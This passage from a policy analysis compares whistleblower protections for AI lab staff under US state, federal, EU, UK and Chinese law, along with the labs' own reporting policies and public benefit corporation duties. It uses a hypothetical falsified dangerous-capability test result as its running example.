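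These clauses don't protect contractors, even though labs often hire them to find weaknesses in models by attacking them. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A contractor who works full-time for one lab for a long time could argue in court that she is really an employee.

Courts have had little time to interpret these protections. Devin Kim's California suit against xAI might help show how judges treat dismissals that follow safety warnings. SB 53 would normally apply only if xAI dismissed him after 1 January 2026, and the older general law would cover an earlier dismissal.

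### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied most of California's wording into SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 20 covers the same employees, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and requires the same anonymous channel with monthly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that may receive a report.

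Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no counterpart to California's clauses on the burden of proof, legal fees and injunctions. Under Section 25, the Act creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. The same section lists the failures that can bring a fine of up to $1 million, such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, but the list does not include retaliation. On a plain reading, the Act forbids labs to punish whistleblowers but sets no specific penalty for doing so.

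An employee there would probably be better protected by the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place. Since 2025, that law has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. It also lets them sue.

SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but section 30 doesn't concern reports, and the whistleblower clause is section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but an employee deciding whether to write to a state agency might not want to rely on that.

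New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower clause. Workers there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is in some ways broader than SB 53. It covers contractors as well as employees, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it can protect someone who warns of significant harm to just one person. An employee normally has to raise the problem with the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or there is another good reason not to.

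### Europe, Britain and China

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report breaches of the Act. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2021, and Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. For its first eight months, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive to protect them from retaliation, though a report that also concerned product safety or privacy might have qualified.

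European law protects reports of breaches, so in principle it has the same gap as America's general laws. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous test result may well be a breach. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it doesn't literally violate the rule.

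The people the law protects include contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over someone else's report. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

The law also sometimes protects Europeans who go to the press. They may do so after reporting to an authority, whether or not they told their employer first, if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to them would bring retaliation.

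These rights are most useful to people who work in the EU, such as Mistral's staff in Paris. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if OpenAI then fired her, she would probably have to rely on American law.

Britain has no whistleblower law specifically for AI. Its general law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who reasonably believe they are revealing a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The Act covers most staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and many contractors. Workers qualify for protection most easily by telling their employer. A report to a regulator is usually protected only if the government has listed that regulator for the subject, and a report to a journalist is protected only under strict conditions.

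China has no whistleblower framework for AI safety. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential, but it does not clearly protect the job of an employee who reports a model they think is dangerous.

### The bill in Congress

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would give lab employees the first federal whistleblower protection written for them. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number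 of deaths or dollar amount of damage for such a danger.

They could report to their managers, to regulators and law enforcement, or to any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. A successful complainant would get her job back, twice her lost pay, interest and compensation. No contract could take these rights away, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

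Employees often stand to lose more in unvested shares than in pay. An employee on $300,000 who is out of work for a year would get $600,000 under the double-pay rule, but she might also have lost $2 million in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, and want the bill to state that they can. They also want the bill to protect employees on visas from threats to their immigration status and to set fines for companies of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

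Their most important criticism concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". To be protected, a civil servant only has to report a danger, but a lab employee would also have to reasonably believe that the company had responded badly to it. The company could argue that almost any response, such as a meeting or a new warning label, was appropriate. The requirement fits especially poorly when a problem is first reported, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

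The bill had not become law at the beginning of December 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Grassley's was probably one of them. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it is unclear whether the amendment will survive. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

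The federal government could also weaken state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order that month telling agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. An order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, would have set aside state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, as saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

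According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan has since been reworking the package's frontier safety section so that it would override only weaker state laws. Employees could lose protection even if Congress left the whistleblower clauses alone. For example, if Congress cancelled a lab's duty to publish honest risk assessments, an engineer might no longer be able to report a false one as a violation. The draft did include its own whistleblower protections. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

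### One test result, three reporters

In the earlier example, a model broke into a water utility's control network in 6 of 20 attempts, but the summary for the company's leaders listed 0 of 20. Suppose three people find out before the release, and all reasonably believe that the model could attack a real utility on its own and seriously injure hundreds of people. A safety evaluator tells the state's Attorney General, or the nearest equivalent authority in Europe or Britain. A product engineer tells his manager, and a contractor tells a journalist. The table shows whether the law would likely protect each of them, depending on where they work.

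| Law | Evaluator to an official | Engineer to his manager | Contractor to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected | Only if he reasonably suspects a breach of the law | Not protected |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Protected | Protected by the general law | Not protected |
| New York | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected | Not protected |
| European Union | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach | Protected on the same condition | Only if official reporting has failed or would be too slow or risky |
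| Britain | Protected if the government has listed that authority | Protected | Only under strict conditions |
| S.1792, if it passes | Unclear | Probably protected | Not protected |

The Californian engineer's legal position depends on timing. Before the release, the false figure appears only in an internal document, and that may not break any law. He might still argue that the company is ignoring its own safety framework, if the framework requires leaders to review accurate results. His case becomes much stronger once the company publishes the figure of 0 of 20, because he can then report a false public statement.

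It is unclear whether S.1792 would protect the evaluator, because the bill does not expressly mention state officials. She would be safer telling a member of Congress, although in California she might then lose the protection of SB 53. The contractor could also improve her position by telling someone else. A report to a public body could protect her in New York, and a report to Congress could protect her under S.1792. In California, SB 53 would not protect her no matter whom she told.

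### Trade secrets, leaks and unfounded reports

Companies have reasons to resist wider protection. A report about a dangerous model may contain technical details that a competitor or foreign government would pay for, and an official's computer may be easier to hack than a lab's. A report explaining how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous if it leaked. Employees can also be mistaken, or use a safety complaint to delay a deserved dismissal.

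The worry about unfounded reports is the easiest to answer, because neither SB 53 nor S.1792 protects an employee from retaliation for a report made without reasonable grounds. A company can still discipline a whistleblower for conduct unrelated to the report, and SB 53 allows this even while an injunction is in force. SB 53's demanding standard of proof means that a lab will sometimes keep a poor employee because it cannot document its reasons for dismissal well enough. That seems a small burden for a company that has the money to keep good records.

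The security worry deserves more attention because SB 53 sends reports to the Attorney General without requiring that they be kept confidential. Lawmakers could require secure channels and trained staff without reducing the right to report, and this would protect both the whistleblower's identity and the company's secrets. Going to the press is much riskier, but none of the American laws described here protects a private lab's staff for doing that. Even in Europe, a person normally has to try the authorities first.

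Existing law limits the trade-secret objection. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Like the older whistleblower laws, this immunity does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. SB 53 may protect an evaluator who reports such a danger if her employer dismisses her, but she may be less sure of a defence if it sues her in federal court for revealing how the model works.

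## What do the labs' own whistleblowing policies promise?

A company can promise not to punish reports that no law protects, such as a product engineer's warning about a dangerous but lawful model. OpenAI makes this promise for almost any safety concern. Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers breaches of its own safety framework, and it keeps its other whistleblowing policies private. No other frontier lab appears to have published a full policy by early December 2026. Employees may find even the published promises hard to enforce in court.

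### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

OpenAI first published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It therefore covers contractors, unlike California's SB 53, but OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first if the matter is not urgent and does not involve OpenAI's staff.

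OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's policies on safe development. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It doesn't have to involve a broken rule or a minimum number of deaths. OpenAI's examples include departures from the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing and weak safeguards.

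OpenAI employees can report misconduct to their manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or corporate security, or anonymously through a hotline, the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Barring exceptional circumstances, OpenAI promises the employee an update within 30 days of the report.

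OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them often takes a lot of technical context, but an employee can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose advice leaders can override, according to the Future of Life Institute.

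OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, sets no deadline for it, and promises only to tell the employee when it is over. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they appear only in the rules for misconduct.

The evaluator who reads 0 of 20 in the leaders' summary, when the true result was 6 of 20, does not know whether somebody changed the figure on purpose, which would be misconduct, or copied an old result by mistake, which would be a safety concern. She would do well to report possible misconduct, since she needs only a reasonable belief that it may have occurred, and the deadlines would then apply. Those deadlines may still be too slow for her. With the release two days away, OpenAI could acknowledge her report on the day of the launch and update her four weeks later without breaking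 either promise. The policy does not oblige the company to delay the release.

The review of safety concerns suits her case well in one way, because Compliance is supposed to find out whether decision-makers have enough information, and those in her case have a false figure. The review is much weaker when leaders know about a danger and accept it. Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring. Compliance could have examined the executives' reply and concluded that the right people had already made the decision.

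### Breaches of Anthropic's safety framework

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct and lawbreaking. Anthropic wrote the public policy for employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models also seem able to use it. Anyone using the policy can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system, and the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the RSP.

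An employee can use this policy only to report breaches of the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company revises often and which reached version 3.4 in July. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 retreated from an earlier commitment to pause development. An employee who thought the old terms required Anthropic to pause could have reported a breach before that change, but probably not after it. An OpenAI employee could raise the same worry as a safety concern, regardless of what the company's Preparedness Framework required at the time.

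A narrow scope also has an advantage, because it is easier to show that someone broke a written rule than that a model is dangerous. The RSP has rules on the contents, publication and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. An evaluator who found a false test result in a risk report would probably have a clear breach to report, but she would have a harder case if the false result appeared only in an internal summary.

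Anthropic's staff have other channels for concerns that do not involve a breach. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

The table compares the three procedures. The entries on Anthropic's deadlines and appeals rely on the Future of Life Institute, which assessed the 24 March 2026 version of the policy and gave it no credit for either.

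| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security or the anonymous line | Colleagues, Compliance or the anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| First reply | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline | No deadline |
| Later news | An update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends | No deadline |
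| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned | None found |

SB 53 fills some of these gaps, but AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or yearly notice of employees' rights that the law requires. OpenAI may provide all three in practice, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect them.

### When the chief executive is the problem

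The evaluator might come to believe that the chief executive ordered the change from 6 to 0. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. But the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager", and the policy does not specify what happens when the findings concern the chief executive, whose only manager is the board.

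AIWI lists the lack of a separate process for senior leaders among the gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that whistleblowers could also report to a board member or committee, but the policy does not list the board as a channel. The Institute's July 2026 index gave OpenAI full marks for a separate executive channel, which seems generous if staff cannot find that channel in the policy.

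At Anthropic, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the company's president, according to AIWI. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders. The president, Daniela Amodei, is another founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kaplan and Daniela Amodei have founders' stakes, so they are not disinterested judges of whether a release should go ahead, though they may know the framework better than anyone and care about it a great deal. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no credit for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

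### Officials, journalists and outside evaluators

Anyone who works for OpenAI may report to a regulator, the police, Congress or another government body without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against a report made in good faith. This promise is broader than SB 53 because it covers more staff and mentions Congress.

Journalists and private safety organisations are not authorities, and OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. In the policy's appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law sometimes protects people who go public, but the rest of the policy has no such exception. OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance for American national security.

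The same list of misconduct includes improper system access and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI could therefore point to written rules on messaging, e-mail access and outside contacts when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Its promise about outside reporting did not cover any of the safety organisations they had spoken to.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, objects that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This is a fair criticism of the policy. OpenAI forbids only *unauthorised* disclosure, and the researchers say they stayed within their job mandates, but the policy does not specify who can authorise a conversation with an evaluator or how an employee can later prove it was authorised.

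Anthropic may give its staff more freedom than OpenAI does to report concerns outside the company. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for protecting reports about AI risk to regulators and outside safety bodies, and gave OpenAI none. The institute gave Anthropic no credit for protecting disclosure to the media, even after other channels have failed.

### What happens to the employee afterwards

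OpenAI says it may contact employees 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. It names cases involving retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, but not safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of active monitoring and found it at none of the nine companies.

A month or so is a short time to check for retaliation, because an employer can retaliate slowly. If an evaluator reported misconduct on 1 March and OpenAI closed the case on 31 March, the last check would come by 15 May. If her manager then gave her a poor review in December and she lost her job before her shares vested the following spring, the policy would not require anyone to ask whether her report contributed. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company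 needs some exception like this, since a report should not exempt anyone from criticism of her work, but a manager who was retaliating would describe his actions the same way.

Some lab employees expect this kind of treatment. One quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for labs to publish their policies, said that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out if someone took training on how to report. AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and those who talk to a whistleblower charity may trust their employers less than most employees do. Still, their answers show a fear of retaliation that a well-written policy alone cannot remove.

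Anonymous reporting reduces the danger if the technology works. OpenAI says it has no access to data that could identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, but outsiders have only the company's word for this. The policy also plainly says that OpenAI can ask these users questions through the line without learning who they are, so it is odd that the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no credit for anonymous two-way communication.

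### Audits and figures

Anthropic promised in its policy to check compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI considers it the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure or who would conduct the reviews. The promise is therefore weaker than a commitment to regular independent audits. The Future of Life Institute found neither an audit nor adequate measurement of results at any lab.

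During a review of the RSP, Anthropic also informally gave METR some information about how much staff used its reporting channel. AIWI mentions the disclosure but gives no number, so readers can't tell whether employees had made no reports or dozens. No lab is known to publish such figures regularly.

It is fairly common for companies in other industries to publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. Labs could do the same without naming anyone or revealing trade secrets, though a lab with only two or three cases might have to combine several years of data.

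Figures on what happened to employees who reported concerns would be far more useful than the number of reports, which can also be low because employees are afraid. If 20 employees reported concerns at a company where 15% of staff normally leave each year, about 3 of them would be expected to leave within a year. If 10 left, some might have resigned because they had already lost faith in the company, but the gap would be large enough to need an explanation. The share of anonymous reports would also help, since a fall over several years could mean that employees were less afraid to give their names.

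### Can an employee enforce the policy?

AIWI explains that an internal policy gives employees enforceable rights only if the company states this explicitly and does not disclaim it in their employment contracts. American technology companies usually include an at-will clause in those contracts, and OpenAI's policy has no binding language to counter one. A dismissed employee could argue that the policy formed an implied contract. American courts have sometimes accepted that argument about staff handbooks, but a signed at-will clause makes it much harder to win.

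Regulators can do little when a company breaks its own policy, since they enforce laws and not internal rules. If only the policy protects an employee's report, the company itself usually decides whether anyone retaliated against her. OpenAI says it may discipline or dismiss people who retaliate, but OpenAI also decides whether to do so.

The policy can still help someone with a claim under a statute. For example, if OpenAI skipped steps it promised, her lawyer could use this as evidence that the official reason for her dismissal was false. But she might have trouble getting the records. AIWI warns that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, over its discussions of reports and investigations.

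Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not determine the legal basis for this. Anthropic may simply have meant statutes such as SB 53. If it meant to give all its staff a separate right against retaliation, they would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's staff.

A lab could remove the doubt by stating clearly that its policies create individually enforceable rights and naming the people who hold them, as AIWI asks companies to do. Under SB 53, labs already risk lawsuits from dismissed safety staff who had complained about safety. If executives fear that the new right would invite such lawsuits from every dismissed employee who had once complained, they could limit it to reports made on reasonable grounds.

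Until then, employees take a risk by reporting internally first. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first gone to their employers, as had 95% of whistleblowers in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations, so they don't establish how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. A higher risk is plausible, though, because an employer can hardly punish a report it does not know about.

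Reporting only to her employer can also leave an employee without one of her legal protections, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not cover someone who has not reported to the SEC. AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they use the company's channel, and the evaluator with two days until the release would have to find one quickly.

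### What the other labs have disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about the other labs' whistleblowing policies comes from the labs' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys. Outsiders cannot check those answers against a published policy.

Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation and tells employees and contractors where to report, but its more detailed policies are internal. In late 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute that these policies protected former employees, contractors and suppliers, and covered misleading statements to regulators and evaluators. It said it acknowledged reports within 7 days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that a whistleblower could go to outsiders if Google missed those deadlines. Going by these answers, Google's promises are better than either published policy.

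Google's policy may protect disclosure to outside parties less than its survey answer suggests. Asked a question that gave journalists as an example, Google said it broadly protects such disclosure when internal channels fail, but it also said in the survey that some of its agreements limit public disclosure. OpenAI chose the same answer to the question about outside parties and added a note about government agencies, although it treats media leaks as misconduct. According to AIWI, a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands ranked Google in the bottom three, though it was not specifically about AI safety.

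xAI described a much weaker policy in the same survey. It covered only violations of the law, set no deadlines and did not name any prohibited forms of retaliation. Staff could report anonymously, but xAI specified no technical measures to protect their identity. Under that policy, the warnings that Devin Kim says he gave about Grok would have counted only if they concerned something illegal. xAI gave these answers before SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and did not answer the next survey, so they may be out of date.

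Meta's code of conduct refers to an unpublished Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a separate protocol for AI risks, covering breaches of its safety framework and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Employees would be able to report anonymously. Their reports would eventually reach an internal governance body, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who presumably has a competing interest in releasing the models. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, in late 2025 whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, and neither replied.

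Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report problems or suspected fraud, but it is unclear whether "users" includes staff. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report breaches of the law or company rules to a compliance officer, and it bans retaliation. Alibaba does not publish the detailed procedure, and the Future of Life Institute found no provisions specific to AI safety. The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing but answered other parts, so it may have unpublished internal rules.

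## What does public benefit corporation status oblige a lab to do?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) must name a public benefit in its charter, weigh that benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and report to shareholders on its progress every two years. Its directors may put safety before profit but do not have to. People harmed by the company cannot sue the directors for weighing the interests badly, and no court appears to have enforced a PBC's stated purpose.

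Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and 41 states had one by 2025, according to Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* (2025). Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, followed in 2013. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, the business that OpenAI's nonprofit controls. None of the other seven companies in the AI Safety Index has this status, though xAI once had Nevada's version.

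### The duty to balance

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any benefit qualifies if it has a good effect, or reduces a bad one, on some group other than the shareholders. The section lists literary and artistic benefits as well as medical and scientific ones, so a lab could meet this requirement by naming support for literature as its benefit.

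Anthropic chose "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" as its public benefit purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute. That purpose includes developing AI as well as doing so responsibly, so directors could cite it to justify releasing a model as easily as delaying it.

Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected, and the stated benefit, but it doesn't rank or weight them. If a PBC's board learns that a model broke into a water utility's control network in 6 of 20 attempts, the board has to consider the utility's customers but may still approve the release.

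The law then protects the directors' decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A board that had read the false figure of 0 of 20 would probably also count as informed, because Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers.

Under section 365, owning shares does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest, so a "disinterested" director can have a financial stake in the company, unlike the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth an average of about $21 billion each at the offer price, and a founder on the board could still be legally disinterested in a decision to release a model.

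Section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders a report every two years. The report must contain the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it.

### Who can take the directors to court

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct or its stated benefit affects that person. If a model cut off a city's water, residents could still sue the company for negligence, but they could not argue that its directors had failed to balance their interests. The PBC provisions also do not assign any public official to enforce the duty.

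Under section 367, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. At a private company valued at $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. Very few investors own that much of one company, and most who do bought it to make money.

To sue, shareholders of a listed company must together own at least 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million figure is lower for any company worth more than $100 million, so it would apply to any frontier lab that lists its shares. Anthropic's offer price of $83 valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is about $30 billion. Once it had listed, roughly 24,100 shares were enough at that price. A thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could qualify by suing together. If an accident then halved the share price before they filed, they would need about 48,200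 shares.

Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting safety. It also made it easier to sue them for neglecting profit, because shareholders' financial interests are among the interests directors must balance. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must also meet the usual conditions, such as having owned stock when the board made the disputed decision.

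Shareholders who win a suit against the directors might not collect any damages from them. Delaware companies' certificates commonly exempt directors from damages for careless decisions. PBC law extends that protection to a failure to balance shareholder and public interests, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A court order stopping a dangerous release would be more useful, but shareholders would have to learn of the release in time to seek one.

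### The first ruling on PBC directors

In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery protected a PBC's board from shareholders who wanted a better deal. This was the first time any court had ruled directly on PBC directors' duties, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as the court's first on directors' duty to balance competing interests when control of a company changes hands.

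In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against three directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two lenders that already owned about a quarter of the company offered new money on terms that would also convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares. The deal would raise their stake to almost 85% at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 a share in the last funding round, in 2021. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the three directors, acting as a special committee, approved the deal without one.

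The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that it should have searched harder for a better offer. Cook, a judge on the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes, pointed out that this complaint concerned only one of the three interests the directors had to balance. In a later brief, the shareholders argued that there was no record of any balancing. Cook answered that they had to allege facts showing that none took place, and that they could have demanded the company's records before they sued.

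A shareholder who suspected a lab's board of ignoring a danger would have the same difficulty, because the evidence is inside the company. The evaluator who knows the true result was 6 of 20 could supply that evidence, but California's SB 53 does not protect reports to shareholders.

Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported in 2025 that legal scholars could not find one case in which a Delaware PBC was held liable for failing to pursue its mission. Cook's decision did not change that, and no later decision appears to have changed it by early December 2026. The law firm Weil still calls the case law scarce, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to soon. A board therefore has little reason to fear a suit for neglecting its company's purpose, though the absence of cases doesn't prove that judges would refuse to enforce one.

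### Must an ordinary company maximise profit?

In Delaware, directors of ordinary companies must broadly aim to maximise profit, but courts supervise them less closely than people who value PBC status often imply when they claim that the law forces companies to do so. The Future of Life Institute says only that the law "may" force them to.

Cook explains that directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. But under the business judgment rule, a court normally leaves a decision alone if the directors had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and were not grossly negligent, which in Delaware means close to reckless. PBC directors have similar protection.

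Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost a lab $3 billion in profit, save it $1 billion in expected lawsuits, and spare the public $10 billion in expected harm. Shareholders would lose $2 billion overall. An ordinary corporation's board is not allowed to delay the model simply because the public would gain more than shareholders would lose. It could still delay if it believed that a safer reputation would be worth at least another $2 billion over the years, and a court would be very unlikely to overrule that judgment. A PBC's board could delay the model and give the $10 billion in avoided public harm as its reason. It could also consider that harm and still release the model on time.

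Directors of ordinary corporations run a greater risk when they openly reject shareholders' financial interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, sued the site's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, who together controlled the company. The two had justified a takeover defence as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture, and a Delaware court struck it down.

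The legal difference is greatest when a board sells control of the company. If one buyer offers $100 billion for a lab and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $90 billion and would keep it, an ordinary board that has decided to sell generally has to take the higher offer. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, wrote in 2014 that such a board cannot consider which bidder would be the more responsible owner. A PBC's board can take this into account, and Cook's ruling confirms that it has no duty simply to get the highest price. Cook left open whether a court should check more closely than usual that the board had balanced the interests reasonably.

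So an ordinary board can already choose to be careful in most safety decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) acknowledge this in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, but argue that other legal and social norms still push managers towards profit. For example, shareholders elect the directors, and executives usually own shares. PBC status does not remove either pressure.

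### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company on 9 March 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. xAI became a benefit corporation in April. The press noticed only after another filing in late November, which The Information reported under a headline about the company's "positive impact" goal.

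xAI had formally taken on stricter reporting duties than Delaware imposes. According to The Decoder, Nevada required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. But xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 and ended its public benefit corporation status without announcing it, after little more than one yearly reporting period.

In November 2024 xAI joined a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, and it told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated this claim as late as May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. The Future of Life Institute's account of the episode does not establish the reason for the error, but xAI's lawyers may have copied an old description without checking it.

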